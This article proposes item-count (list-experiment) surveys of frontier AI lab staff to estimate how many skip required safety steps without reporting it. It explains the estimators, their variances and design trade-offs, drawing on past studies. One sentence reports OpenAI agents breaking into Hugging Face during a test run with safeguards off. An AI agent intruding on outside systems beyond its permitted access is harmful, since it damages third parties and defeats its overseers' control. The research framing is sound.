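# Item-count surveys of frontier AI lab staff about unreported safety shortcuts, and whether a direct-question placebo test can validate them

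## How an item-count survey of lab staff would work

An item-count survey, or list experiment, estimates how common a behaviour is among people who would rather not admit to it. Each respondent reads a short list of statements and reports how many are true, without saying which. A random half of the respondents sees an extra statement about the sensitive behaviour, and the difference between the two halves' average counts estimates the share of people for whom that statement is true. Researchers have used the method to study subjects such as racial prejudice, vote buying and drug use. It might also be used to estimate how many employees of frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have taken a shortcut around a required safety procedure without reporting it to anyone. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an item-count survey of lab staff on any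 subject, so the design is a proposal.

### Why ask the staff

Frontier labs depend on safety procedures that people carry out. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set, pieced together mostly from public documents. A person reviews the code that AI agents write before it enters the company's codebase, and a person approves most commands outside a permitted list. Some agents run in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Automated monitors log what the agents do, and human auditors examine a minority of cases in depth.

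An employee can skip many of these steps without it showing in the records. The log entry for an approved code change may look the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on the change or ten seconds. An evaluator can drop the slowest third of a set of tests, write up the rest, and still file a finished report. The employee knows about the shortcut, and perhaps a colleague or two do, but management may not and a regulator almost certainly does not.

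Outsiders mostly depend on what the labs choose to tell them. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the labs often run without their safeguards, and that nobody should fully trust the labs' own accounts of model safety (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026). According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, whistleblowing is probably the only way for the public and regulators to find out whether a lab applies its voluntary safety standards.

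A whistleblower reveals one case, but it takes a survey to estimate how many employees skip required steps. If one in fifty does, the lab has a few careless people, but if one in three does, the procedures probably do not fit the work, and disciplining individuals will not help.

The simplest survey would ask lab staff a direct yes-or-no question about unreported shortcuts. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a direct poll of AI workers by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, in which 82% said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. A marketing firm's poll is weak evidence about the frontier labs. Admitting to that silence is also fairly comfortable because it puts much of the blame on the company, whereas someone who admits to an unreported shortcut takes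 the blame personally.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) theorises that sensitivity bias, the gap between reports and truth that arises because a question is sensitive, requires four conditions. The respondent must have in mind a person or organisation that might learn the answer, believe that they could work it out, believe that they prefer a particular answer, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. For a lab employee thinking of the employer, the preferred answer is obvious and the consequences are easy to imagine. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 over disputed claims that they had mishandled sensitive information (Koch et al., 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). An item count is meant to weaken the belief that the employer could work out the answer, but it doesn't remove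 the fear of what would happen if the employer did.

### What counts as an unreported safety shortcut

The survey needs a definition of an unreported safety shortcut that respondents can apply in a few seconds. A workable definition is that, in the past 12 months, the respondent personally skipped or cut short a safety step that the employer's rules required for the work they were doing, and did not report it through any channel.

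The rule may come from a published safety framework, an internal policy or a standing instruction from a team lead. Steps that no rule required do not count. A step was "cut short" if the respondent knowingly did it too superficially to serve its purpose. A channel is any route to someone with responsibility for the matter, such as a manager, the security team, an incident tracker, the board or a regulator. It includes anonymous lines of the kind that xAI promises for concerns about noncompliance, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. Complaining to a friend does not count as a report. The definition counts people, not shortcuts, so someone who waved through forty code reviews counts the same as someone who waved through one.

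A shortcut that the respondent only witnessed does not count, because thirty people may watch one colleague skip a test, and a survey of witnesses would then count that lapse thirty times. Disagreement with policy does not count either, so an employee who thinks the required tests are far too weak but runs every one of them has taken no shortcut. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), a set of answers about company whistleblowing policies, makes a similar distinction. It lists violations of a company's public safety framework separately from credible safety concerns that may not involve breaking a specific policy, and from pressure to compromise safety standards.

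A reportable incident also differs from a shortcut because it is an outcome. Most shortcuts lead to no incident, and an incident can happen when every employee has followed the rules. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in which OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off, according to Gioino. This was a serious incident, but on OpenAI's account, leaving the safeguards off was a choice about how to run the test, so no employee need have taken a shortcut. Equipment can also fail without anyone taking a shortcut. Karl Koch, who founded a support group for AI whistleblowers, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview, that one frontier company had basically no working monitoring for three to four weeks after a major release. Most of its staff took no shortcut in those weeks, but an engineer who had been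 told to stop work if the monitor failed would have taken one by carrying on and telling nobody.

Some cases are hard to classify. In the labs' published governance documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named authority that may permit temporary deployment before an audit. An employee who deploys early with that permission has followed the procedure and should answer no, even if the decision would make an outsider uneasy. If the same employee was responsible for completing the audit afterwards and skipped it without telling anyone, they should answer yes.

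Code review is a harder case. An engineer might skim several thousand lines of code that an agent wrote overnight, then approve them. Among their doubts about the controls that labs describe, Carlucci and colleagues include whether human reviewers can handle the volume of code changes. Under the definition, the engineer took a shortcut if the rule required more than a skim and the engineer knew it. But where everybody skims, "review" comes to mean skimming, and an honest engineer may not count this as a shortcut. The survey would then find fewer shortcuts than an outside auditor would. Better anonymity would not fix this, because the engineer isn't hiding anything.

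A manager may also approve a shortcut. Suppose an engineer tells the team lead that an evaluation will not finish before launch, and the lead says to ship anyway. The engineer should answer no, because telling a manager counts as reporting. The lead should answer yes, because the lead cut the step short without the authority to do so and did not report it further. This seems right, but it means that a lab where managers routinely fail to pass on such reports could show a low figure.

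### The procedure

Miller introduced the item count technique in 1984. Later authors have also called it the list experiment, the unmatched count and the veiled approach. Blair and colleagues collected the studies from 1984 through 2017, and the range of topics has kept growing since. *The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (2023) used a list to estimate how many people had come close to ending their relationship. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) used two lists, each with four control items, to measure views about transgender people at work.

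The best-known example is Kuklinski and colleagues' 1997 study of racial prejudice, which EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* retells. The interviewer read out a list of things that sometimes make people angry or upset and asked only how many of them upset the respondent. One group heard about a higher petrol tax, corporate pollution and million-dollar contracts for athletes. The other group heard the same three items plus "a black family moving in next door". The first group averaged 1.95 and the second 2.37. The difference of 0.42 suggests that the extra item upset 42% of respondents.

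For lab staff, the same procedure would run as follows.

1. The surveyor splits the respondents at random into two halves.
2. One half reads four control items, which are harmless statements. The other half reads the same four and the sensitive item, in shuffled order.
3. Each respondent gives one number, the count of statements that are true.
4. Both halves then answer the direct question about the sensitive item.
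5. The surveyor subtracts the average count in the four-item half from the average count in the five-item half.

A basic item count doesn't need a direct question, but researchers add one because the direct answers can make the estimate more precise and make certain placebo tests possible.

C is the number of control items that are true of a person, and S is 1 if the sensitive item is true of them and 0 if not. People in the four-item half report C, and people in the five-item half report C + S. Because people are assigned to the halves at random, the average of C is the same in both, apart from luck. Subtracting the four-item average from the five-item average therefore gives an estimate of the average of S, which is the prevalence of the sensitive item. Researchers call this estimate the difference in means.

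### A list for lab staff

Both halves would see the opening "In the past 12 months" and these control items:

- I used an AI chatbot for something unrelated to work.
- I put off a routine task until a colleague reminded me.
- I read a book about the history of science or technology.
- I started learning a new language, human or programming.

The five-item half would also see the sensitive item:

- I skipped or shortened a required safety step and did not report it.

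The sensitive item is much shorter than the full definition, as a compromise, because a version that named every channel would run to three lines and stand out from the other items. A separate box explaining what a safety step is would have to go to both halves of the sample to keep them comparable, and it would reveal the survey's purpose before anyone had counted. The item about putting off a routine task is included so that the shortcut isn't the only small workplace lapse on the list. However, people who put things off may also be people who skip steps, and a pilot would have to check for that.

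The control items also avoid anything the employer can look up. Statements about reading habits are safer than statements about team changes, conference travel or late expense claims, which would suit office workers but appear in company records. If a lab obtained the individual answers and could link them to names, a manager could use those records to work out an employee's control count and subtract it from the number reported.

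As a running example, suppose that 1,000 lab employees respond, 500 in each half. The true prevalence is 20%, so 200 respondents have taken an unreported shortcut. When asked directly, 5% of the respondents answer yes. These 50 people are the admitters, and the other 150 shortcut-takers, who answer no, are the withholders. The control count has a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) of 0.75 and is uncorrelated with having taken a shortcut.

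These are round figures chosen for the arithmetic, and nobody knows the real ones. The assumed sensitivity bias of 15 percentage points is fairly large. Blair and colleagues compared item counts with direct questions across many subjects and found biases typically smaller than 10 points. A thousand respondents is also optimistic. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that there are probably a few thousand people worldwide in a position to see the core safety problems.

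The four control items can produce the assumed variance of 0.75 if they are independent and the chatbot item is true of 90% of staff, the routine-task and book items of 50% each, and the language item of 20%. The average control count is then 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.1. Each item's variance is its share of yeses times its share of noes, and the four sum to 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.75. If everyone counts honestly, the half of staff given five items should average 2.3, and the difference of 0.2 recovers the true 20%. Any single survey's estimate would be somewhat off because of sampling error.

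### Counts that give people away

The mixture of common and rare items protects the respondents. EGAP points out that anyone who answers "all" or "none" has revealed a position on every item in the list, and that respondents may shift their counts up or down to look better. In the running example, honest answers would fall out like this:

| Count reported | Four-item half | Five-item half | Shortcut-takers among the five-item respondents with this count |
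|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 22.5% | 18.4% | 2% |
| 2 | 43.5% | 39.3% | 11% |
| 3 | 27.5% | 30.7% | 28% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 60% |
| 5 | not possible | 0.9% | 100% |

Anyone who reports a count of five reveals that they have taken a shortcut, because all five items must apply to them. Survey researchers call this problem a ceiling effect. Of the roughly 100 people in the five-item half who have taken a shortcut, four or five would have to report a five to be honest. If all of them reported four instead, the estimate would fall from 20% to 19.1%, which is tolerable.

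A carelessly chosen list would lower the estimate far more. If each of the four control items were true of 90% of staff, every statement on the list would be true of about 66% of shortcut-takers. If that 66% all reported one fewer than their true count, the estimate would fall to about 7%, not far above the 5% who admit taking shortcuts when asked directly.

Rare control items create a floor effect. A count of zero clears the respondent, which is harmless, but a count of one can expose a shortcut-taker. If each control item were true of only 5% of staff, most people's honest control count would be zero, so a one would probably point to the shortcut. In the five-item half, 54% of the people who reported a one would be shortcut-takers, compared with 2% with the mixed list. A frightened shortcut-taker to whom no control item applied would therefore have a strong reason to answer zero.

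The mixed list only partly solves the problem. A count of four doesn't prove that someone has taken a shortcut, but 60% of the people who report that count in the five-item half have taken one, three times the rate among staff in general. Employees can sense that a high count looks bad without calculating the probability. With more control items, fewer people would have counts near the maximum, but the counts would also be more spread out, making the estimate less precise.

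### The assumptions

The surveyor controls random assignment, but the difference in means also relies on two assumptions about respondents. The "no liars" assumption is that everyone for whom the sensitive item is true includes it in their count. The "no design effects" assumption is that adding the sensitive item does not change how people count the control items.

Using the direct question requires two more assumptions. Monotonicity means that nobody falsely answers yes to the direct question. Treatment independence means that people's answers to it don't depend on whether their list included the sensitive item.

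In the running example, the estimate depends most on the no-liars assumption. It requires the 150 withholders, who will not tell the truth when asked directly, to give a truthful count.

### The AIWI survey

*Hidden Topics* (2026) applies item counts to AI models rather than people, to draw out positions that direct questions may not reveal. Sample size is a persistent concern in surveys of people, but it hardly matters with models because a researcher can run the same list thousands of times.

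The closest existing effort to survey human staff is by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the nonprofit Koch founded, which anonymously passes employees' questions to independent experts and helps employees find lawyers. AIWI invites any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta to take its survey. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. The survey has a five-minute core and a ten-minute extension, and covers awareness of concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how concerns are evaluated, and channels for disclosure. AIWI's description doesn't suggest that the survey uses an item count or asks respondents about their own shortcuts.

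Any survey of lab staff has to verify that people work at a lab without learning who they are. AIWI promises not to track internet addresses or use cookies, suggests using a personal device on a private network, and makes every question optional, including the employer's name. To verify employment, it relies on its recruitment channels, trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and a search for contradictory answers and odd navigation, instead of work email addresses. AIWI says that it collects no metadata, but also that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch impostors. It may mean only timings and clicks, but the employees a survey of shortcuts most needs will read both statements closely.

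AIWI has promised a report, but its survey page gives no results. Koch described early findings from a survey of insiders to The Cognitive Revolution but did not say how many people had responded. AIWI had sent a separate link for each company through its network and then added a public call. Over 90% of respondents could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and about half had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. 55% did not know about the internal whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have.

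These percentages come with no sample size, and the respondents came through a whistleblower group's own contacts, so the results cannot represent lab staff in general. Recruitment will not be easy for anyone else either. Koch told Transformer that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published whistleblowing policies. When that campaign began, five of the six companies it covered did not publish theirs, according to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*.

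The 55% figure, if roughly right, matters for the wording of the sensitive item. An employee who "did not report it" may have been hiding the shortcut or may not have known where to report it. The item as written counts both, and a lab would need to tell them apart before deciding what to fix. A follow-up question to those who admit to an unreported shortcut could do this, but in the running example it would reach only 50 of the 200.

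## What indirect counting costs in sampling error

In the running example, the direct question gives 5% when the truth is 20%, and asking more people would not help, because the withholders would still answer no. The item count is right on average if its assumptions hold, but the estimate from any single survey may be far from the truth. The standard error is the typical distance between one survey's estimate and the average over many repetitions of the same survey.

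### Where the noise comes from

The difference in means compares two independent averages, so its variance is the sum of theirs. The variance of an average is the variance of the individual answers divided by the number of people who gave them. If the surveyor splits N respondents evenly and π is the prevalence of the sensitive item, the two averages have these variances:

- four-item half: V(C) ÷ (N/2)
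- five-item half: [V(C) + π(1 − π) + 2cov(C, S)] ÷ (N/2)

V(C) is the variance of the control count C, and π(1 − π) is the variance of S, which marks who has taken a shortcut. The covariance, cov(C, S), is positive if people with high control counts are also more likely to have taken a shortcut. Adding the two lines gives the variance of the estimate:

[4V(C) + 2π(1 − π) + 4cov(C, S)] ÷ N

In the running example, the first term is 4 × 0.75 = 3.00, the second is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the third is zero. With 1,000 respondents, the variance is therefore 3.32 ÷ 1,000, and its square root, the standard error, is 5.8 percentage points. With 300 respondents, the standard error is 10.5 points.

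The control items contribute 3.00 of the 3.32, so most of the noise comes from statements about chatbots and books that the surveyor isn't studying. Splitting the sample adds to the noise, but the surveyor doesn't know the average control count in advance and has to use half the sample to estimate it. If the surveyor already knew the average, everybody could read five items, and the 3.32 would fall to 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91.

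The estimate from a direct question has a variance of p(1 − p) ÷ N, where p is the share who answer yes and N is the number of respondents. If p is 5%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and 1.3 points with 300.

Blair and colleagues made a similar comparison for 2,000 respondents, a true prevalence of 50% and a direct question with a bias of 10 points. They used averages from past studies for the variance of the control count (0.75, as in the running example) and the covariance (0.025). The standard error was 1.10 points for the direct question and 4.09 points for the item count, so the item count's variance was about 14 times as large. An item count would need 28,000 respondents to be as precise as 2,000 direct answers.

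The ratio would be worse for lab staff, because direct answers hardly vary when 95% of people give the same one. In the running example, the count has about 70 times the variance of the direct question, so matching the precision of 1,000 direct answers would take roughly 70,000 counts.

### Surveying every employee

The formula above treats the respondents as a random sample from a larger workforce. If a lab instead surveyed every employee and they all replied, the direct question would have no sampling error. It would still be biased, but the surveyor would know exactly what share of staff answer yes. The item-count estimate would still be noisy, because the surveyor would still assign the lists at random.

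Blair, Coppock and Moor, in their *Supplementary Materials*, derive the variance for this case, in which the group of people is fixed and only the assignment is random. Each person could report either C or C + S, and the survey reveals only one of the two. Someone in the five-item half pushes the estimate up by an amount proportional to C + S, whereas the same person in the four-item half pushes it down by an amount proportional to C. The swing between the two is 2C + S, so the noise depends on how much that quantity varies from person to person:

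V(2C + S) ÷ (N − 1) = [4V(C) + π(1 − π) + 4cov(C, S)] ÷ (N − 1)

Here π is the prevalence among the people surveyed. Apart from the trivial change from N to N − 1, this formula differs from the earlier one by including π(1 − π) once instead of twice. The omitted π(1 − π) reflects chance variation in which employees answered, and it makes up only 0.16 of the 3.32 in the running example. If the 1,000 respondents were the entire workforce, the standard error would fall from 5.8 points to 5.6.

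The remaining noise is very large at a small site. OpenAI's UK arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). If 22 of them (20%) had taken an unreported shortcut and all 110 answered honestly, the standard error would be 17 percentage points, and a typical 95% confidence interval would run from below zero to above 50%.

The choice of formula also affects the published ratio slightly. Blair and colleagues used the fixed-group variance for the count and the wider-population variance for the direct question. Using the wider-population variance for both changes the ratio from 14 to 15.

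### When the noisy count is closer to the truth

The root mean square error puts bias and noise on one scale. It is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error. In the running example, in percentage points:

| Method | Bias | Standard error, 1,000 respondents | Root mean square error, 1,000 | Standard error, 300 respondents | Root mean square error, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
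| Direct question | −15 | 0.7 | 15.0 | 1.3 | 15.1 |
| Item count | 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The item count does better at both sample sizes, though this assumes it has no bias because people who withhold the truth when asked directly still count honestly. If the direct question is biased by 15 points, the item count becomes the better choice at about 145 respondents. If the bias is only 5 points, that takes nearly 1,300 respondents.

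Blair and colleagues calculated how biased a direct question has to be before the item count has the lower root mean square error. The threshold is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 respondents (corrected in the *Errata* from 5.5) and 3.9 points for 2,000. The calculation uses a prevalence of 50%, but the thresholds change little at other values. For 300 respondents, the same calculation gives about 10 points. Since the biases in past studies were typically smaller than that, an item-count survey of 300 lab employees makes sense only if they hide more than most survey respondents do. That is plausible for people who fear for their jobs, but the surveyor would have to assume it.

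Of the 264 item-count studies that Blair and colleagues examined, 98 had samples so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth.

Lépine, Treibich and D'Exelle (2020), in *Nothing but the truth*, made the same calculation for two surveys with large apparent biases. One asked 495 sex workers in Senegal about condom use, and the other asked 1,706 women in rural Burkina Faso about violence by their partners. The second resembles the running example, with 5.4% of the women reporting violence when asked directly and an item-count estimate of 23.8%. A sample of 94 in Senegal or 108 in Burkina Faso would have been enough for a single list to beat the direct question. However, the calculation assumes that the item-count estimates are correct, and these sample sizes depend on that assumption.

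An estimate with the lower error can still be too imprecise to be useful. With 1,000 lab respondents and an estimate of 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 31%. That is just narrow enough to rule out both a lab where one in fifty people skips safety steps and a lab where a third do. With 300 respondents, the interval runs from below zero to 41% and rules out neither.

The surveyor may also want to show that staff are hiding something, because the gap between the count and the direct answers is too large to be luck. This takes more data than estimating the prevalence. Blair and colleagues found that a survey of 1,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting a bias of about 16 points. It would have about a 74% chance of detecting the 15-point bias in the running example. With 300 respondents, that chance falls to about 30%, and the bias would have to be about 29 points for the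 chance to reach 80%. The bias in the running example can't be that large, because only 20% of staff have a shortcut to hide.

Blair and colleagues add that protecting respondents may justify the loss of precision. This argument is weaker for a survey that also asks the direct question, because anyone who answers yes to it has given up the list's protection.

### How many staff would have to answer

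Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figures from the company's registration filing. Equally recent lab-wide figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not readily available. For a workforce of Anthropic's size and a prevalence of 20%, a single list would need these response rates:

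| Standard error | Respondents needed | Share of 5,300 employees |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 points | 300 | 6% |
| 5.8 points | 1,000 | 19% |
| 5 points | 1,310 | 25% |
| 4 points | 2,040 | 38% |
| 3 points | 3,570 | 67% |
| 2.4 points | 5,300 | 100% |

A response rate of 19% might be realistic if the company sent the survey itself, but frightened staff would then have the most reason to distrust it. An outside group would find it much harder to reach 1,000 people at one lab. The table's figures also depend on the people who answer resembling those who don't, and a larger sample would not correct for staff who took shortcuts and ignore the invitation.

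The 5,300 employees presumably include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, many of whom have no required safety step to skip. Suppose 2,000 employees do have one, and 20% of those have skipped it without telling anyone. The company-wide prevalence is then only 7.5%, while the standard error with 1,000 respondents barely changes, so the estimate would usually be indistinguishable from zero. The survey should therefore go only to people whose work includes safety steps, but there are far fewer of them. Koch refers to a "few thousand" people worldwide who can see the core safety problems. If that means 3,000, then 1,000 respondents would be a third of them.

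Comparing labs is much harder than estimating one overall figure, because each lab's estimate has its own sampling error. With 2,000 respondents split between two groups, Blair and colleagues found that the groups' prevalence rates must differ by more than 20 points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 3,000 respondents, the gap must still be 18 points or more. If 500 people answered at each of two labs, the gap would have to be about 32 points, such as 10% at one lab and 42% at the other. Even if every employee answered honestly at two labs of Anthropic's size, the gap would have to be nearly 10 points. The same arithmetic applies when one lab repeats the survey to see whether a new rule has worked.

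Individual teams are too small for an item-count survey to give a useful estimate. In a team of 30 where everybody answers, the standard error is about 33 percentage points. If the true prevalence were 20%, roughly one such survey in four would give a negative estimate of the share who had taken a shortcut.

### Double lists

A double list gets more information from the same respondents. Each respondent reports counts for two lists, A and B, with different control items. A random half sees the sensitive item on list A and the other half sees it on list B, so everyone gives one count with the item and one without. The surveyor subtracts the second count from the first for each person, averages the differences within each half, and then averages the two results.

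If the two control counts are C_A and C_B, the variance of this estimate in a wider population is:

[V(C_A − C_B) + π(1 − π)] ÷ N

When the two control counts are unrelated and each has a variance of 0.75, the bracket is 1.50 + 0.16 = 1.66, exactly half of the 3.32 for a single list. This agrees with the reduction of about 50% that Blair and colleagues report for the design, which Miller proposed in 1984. If people who count high on one list also count high on the other, the difference between the two counts varies less and the estimate becomes more precise. The surveyor could achieve this by matching items across the lists, for example by putting the statement about reading a book on the history of science on list A and one about watching a documentary on the same subject on list B.

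In Senegal and Burkina Faso, Lépine and colleagues found that using both lists reduced the standard error by 35% to 42% compared with either list alone. Halving the variance would have reduced the standard error by only 29%, which suggests that the control counts on their two lists were positively correlated. In Burkina Faso, the standard error fell from about 3.5 points to 2.1.

Matching the two lists makes the estimate more precise but weakens the respondent's protection. If every respondent had the same control count on both lists, the estimate would be excellent, but anyone who obtained a person's two counts could subtract one from the other and learn whether that person had taken a shortcut. V(C_A − C_B) measures both the noise in the survey and how well each person is protected from somebody who sees both counts. A lab employee who notices that the lists are similar may leave the shortcut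 out of their count.

A double list also takes longer. Lépine and colleagues' interviewers needed about 10 minutes for the two lists, including the instructions. They read the statements aloud, and the women kept count by moving marbles from one hand to the other behind their backs. An online version would be quicker, but the core of AIWI's survey takes only five minutes. If list A came first, half the respondents would also see the sensitive item there and already be on guard when they counted list B.

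### Choosing control items that offset one another

The surveyor can also reduce V(C) itself by choosing control items that tend not to be true of the same person. On the example list, the routine-task and book items are each true of half the staff and are uncorrelated. If their correlation were −0.5, V(C) would fall from 0.75 to 0.50, and the standard error at 1,000 respondents from 5.8 points to 4.8. According to Blair and colleagues, following Miller's and Glynn's advice on control items, which includes this step, reduces the variance by 40% to 55%.

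Making the control items offset one another too strongly also exposes people. If the two items became "I did my best work in the mornings" and "I did my best work after lunch", and exactly one was true of each person, V(C) would fall to 0.25 and the standard error to 3.6 points. But the control count could never exceed three, so a count of four would prove that someone had taken a shortcut. About 18 of the 100 or so shortcut-takers in the five-item half would have to report a four to answer honestly, whereas only four or five would have to reveal themselves on the original list. If all 18 reported a three instead, the estimate would fall from 20% to about 16%. If all the control items offset one another perfectly, everybody would have the same control count, and each person's total would reveal their answer to the sensitive item.

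The surveyor also has to know how the items are related before using them. Lépine and colleagues chose theirs using an earlier survey that had asked about the same statements. For lab staff, this information would have to come from a pilot, and every employee who took part would have seen the control items before the main survey. Software engineers at other companies might be adequate substitutes in the pilot.

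The table below compares the standard errors of these designs in the running example.

| Design | 1,000 respondents | 300 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Single list, unrelated control items | 5.8 points | 10.5 points |
| Single list, two items with a correlation of −0.5 | 4.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Double list, unrelated control counts | 4.1 points | 7.4 points |
| Double list, control counts with a correlation of 0.5 | 3.0 points | 5.5 points |

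The best design in the table would make a survey of 300 people about as precise as a single list given to 1,000. But with 500 respondents at each of two labs, it could still only detect a gap between the labs of about 17 points or more.

The largest variance reduction that Blair and colleagues list is 88%, from a study of support for an anti-abortion ballot measure whose official vote totals the researchers already knew. No official total exists for unreported shortcuts, but the surveyor does have the answers to the direct question. Combining direct answers with the item counts reduced the variance by 12% to 50% in the applications that Blair and colleagues cite.

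## The estimator that combines counts with direct answers

In the running example, 50 of the 1,000 respondents admit to an unreported shortcut when asked directly. The difference in means does not use these answers. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (Aronow, Coppock and colleagues, 2015) proposes an estimator that treats every direct yes as true and uses the counts only to estimate how many of the people who answered no have also taken a shortcut.

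The combined estimator requires the surveyor to put the direct question to everyone who receives a list. Many surveys put it to a separate group instead. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked workers on the research platform Prolific whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Of the 504 workers who got the direct question, 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 completed a double list, which gave an estimate of 14.2%. Because nobody answered both ways, the researchers could not separate the counts of people who would have admitted using AI from the rest, so they could not use the combined estimator. Separate groups do have the advantage that frightened respondents who receive a list never have to answer the direct question.

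### Deriving the estimate

As before, p is the share of respondents who answer yes to the direct question. D is the difference in average counts between the five-item and four-item halves, calculated only among people who answered no. The combined estimate is:

p + (1 − p) × D

It comes from splitting the prevalence π into two parts:

π = p × (prevalence among people who answered yes) + (1 − p) × (prevalence among people who answered no)

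This is true by arithmetic and needs no assumption. Under monotonicity, nobody confesses falsely, so the prevalence among people who answered yes is 100%. The published proof justifies this step with the assumptions about honest counting, but the step depends on monotonicity. If some people confessed to shortcuts they never took, the prevalence in this group would be below 100% even if everyone counted honestly.

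The prevalence among people who answered no has to be estimated from their counts. On average, D equals the share of withholders among them if three assumptions hold. Treatment independence makes the people who answered no comparable across the two halves. The no-design-effects assumption means these two groups have the same average control count. The no-liars assumption means each withholder in the five-item half adds one to their control count.

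In the running example, 950 people answer no, and 150 of them (15.8%) are withholders. Among the 950, those given four items report an average count of 2.1, and those given five report 2.258. The estimate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 = 0.20, which is the true prevalence.

The difference in means has a similar structure and equals, on average, p times the difference in counts among people who answered yes, plus (1 − p) × D. If the assumptions hold, the difference among people who answered yes should be exactly one, because all of them have taken a shortcut. But with about 25 of them in each half of the running example, the measured difference would typically differ from one by about 0.24. The combined estimator replaces this noisy measurement with one.

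### The variance

For an even split and a large random sample from a wider population, the variance that Aronow and colleagues derive becomes:

[p(1 − π)² ÷ (1 − p) + 2(1 − p)(V₅ + V₄)] ÷ N

V₅ and V₄ are the variances of the counts among people who answered no, in the five-item and four-item halves. The part of the bracket containing them measures the noise in those counts. The other part measures the uncertainty about how many people in the wider population would answer yes.

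In the running example, V₄ is 0.75. V₅ is larger, at 0.883, because it also includes the variation between withholders and people with nothing to hide. The bracket is 0.034 + 3.103 = 3.136, after rounding, compared with 3.32 for the difference in means. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error falls from 5.8 percentage points to 5.6. With 300, it falls from 10.5 to 10.2.

Splitting up the 3.32 shows where the saving comes from:

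| Source of noise | Difference in means | Combined estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of people who answered no | 3.103 | 3.103 |
| Counts of people who answered yes | 0.150 | 0 |
| Chance variation in the number of people who answer yes | 0.067 | 0.034 |
| Total | 3.320 | 3.136 |

The combined estimator discards the admitters' counts, so differences in their reading habits and chatbot use no longer add noise. It is also less affected by an uneven random split, because it counts admitters the same way in either half. If a few more admitters than expected land in the five-item half, the difference in means rises, because the sensitive item adds one to an admitter's count only in that half.

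Aronow and colleagues prove that if the combined estimator's assumptions hold, it always has lower variance in large samples than the estimator that uses counts alone. This holds even if people who answer yes to the direct question tend to have unusually high or low control counts. The proof doesn't establish how much lower the variance is, which depends mostly on how many people answer yes.

### The Mechanical Turk studies

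Aronow and colleagues tried the estimator on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 1,023 people, paid them a dollar each, and analysed 1,014 after excluding two who failed an attention check and seven who skipped questions. A randomly chosen 500 answered five direct questions before seeing any lists, and the other 514 saw the lists first.

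Three of the topics were not especially sensitive: whether the United States should develop nuclear power, whether access to public transport mattered to respondents when choosing a neighbourhood, and whether they watched CNN in an ordinary month. The other two concerned prejudice: whether a Spanish-speaking family moving in next door would upset them, and whether schools should bar Muslims from teaching. The table gives the estimates from the direct-first study, with standard errors in brackets, and the variance reductions from both studies.

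| Topic | Answered yes directly | Difference in means | Combined estimate | Variance reduction, direct question first | Variance reduction, lists first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 65.6% | 74.8% (8.4) | 66.6% (4.8) | 67% | 66% |
| Public transport | 53.8% | 51.3% (7.2) | 62.7% (4.9) | 54% | 52% |
| CNN | 44.4% | 33.8% (10.5) | 53.3% (7.0) | 55% | 60% |
| Muslim teachers | 11.0% | 16.6% (8.1) | 18.7% (7.4) | 15% | 20% |
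| Spanish-speaking neighbours | 10.2% | 3.5% (7.9) | 4.2% (7.4) | 14% | 16% |

The variance fell most for topics on which people had little to hide. On the two questions about prejudice, where only about a tenth of respondents said yes, it fell by about 15% when the direct question came first. The standard error for the question about Muslim teachers fell from 8.1 points to 7.4, which helps but would not change anyone's conclusions.

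Ten months later, the researchers repeated both studies with 1,012 new respondents. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Aronow, Coppock and colleagues, 2014) gives the full results. When the direct question came first, only 6% admitted that Spanish-speaking neighbours would upset them, and the variance fell by 12%.

The table's estimate for Spanish-speaking neighbours is 4.2%, below the 10.2% who openly said yes, which is impossible if those answers were true. The estimate was this low because D was negative: among people who answered no, the group with the extra item reported a slightly lower average count than the group without it. Aronow and colleagues attribute this to sampling error. In a survey as small as 300 lab employees that matched the running example, about one attempt in fourteen would produce a combined estimate below the share who openly admitted a shortcut.

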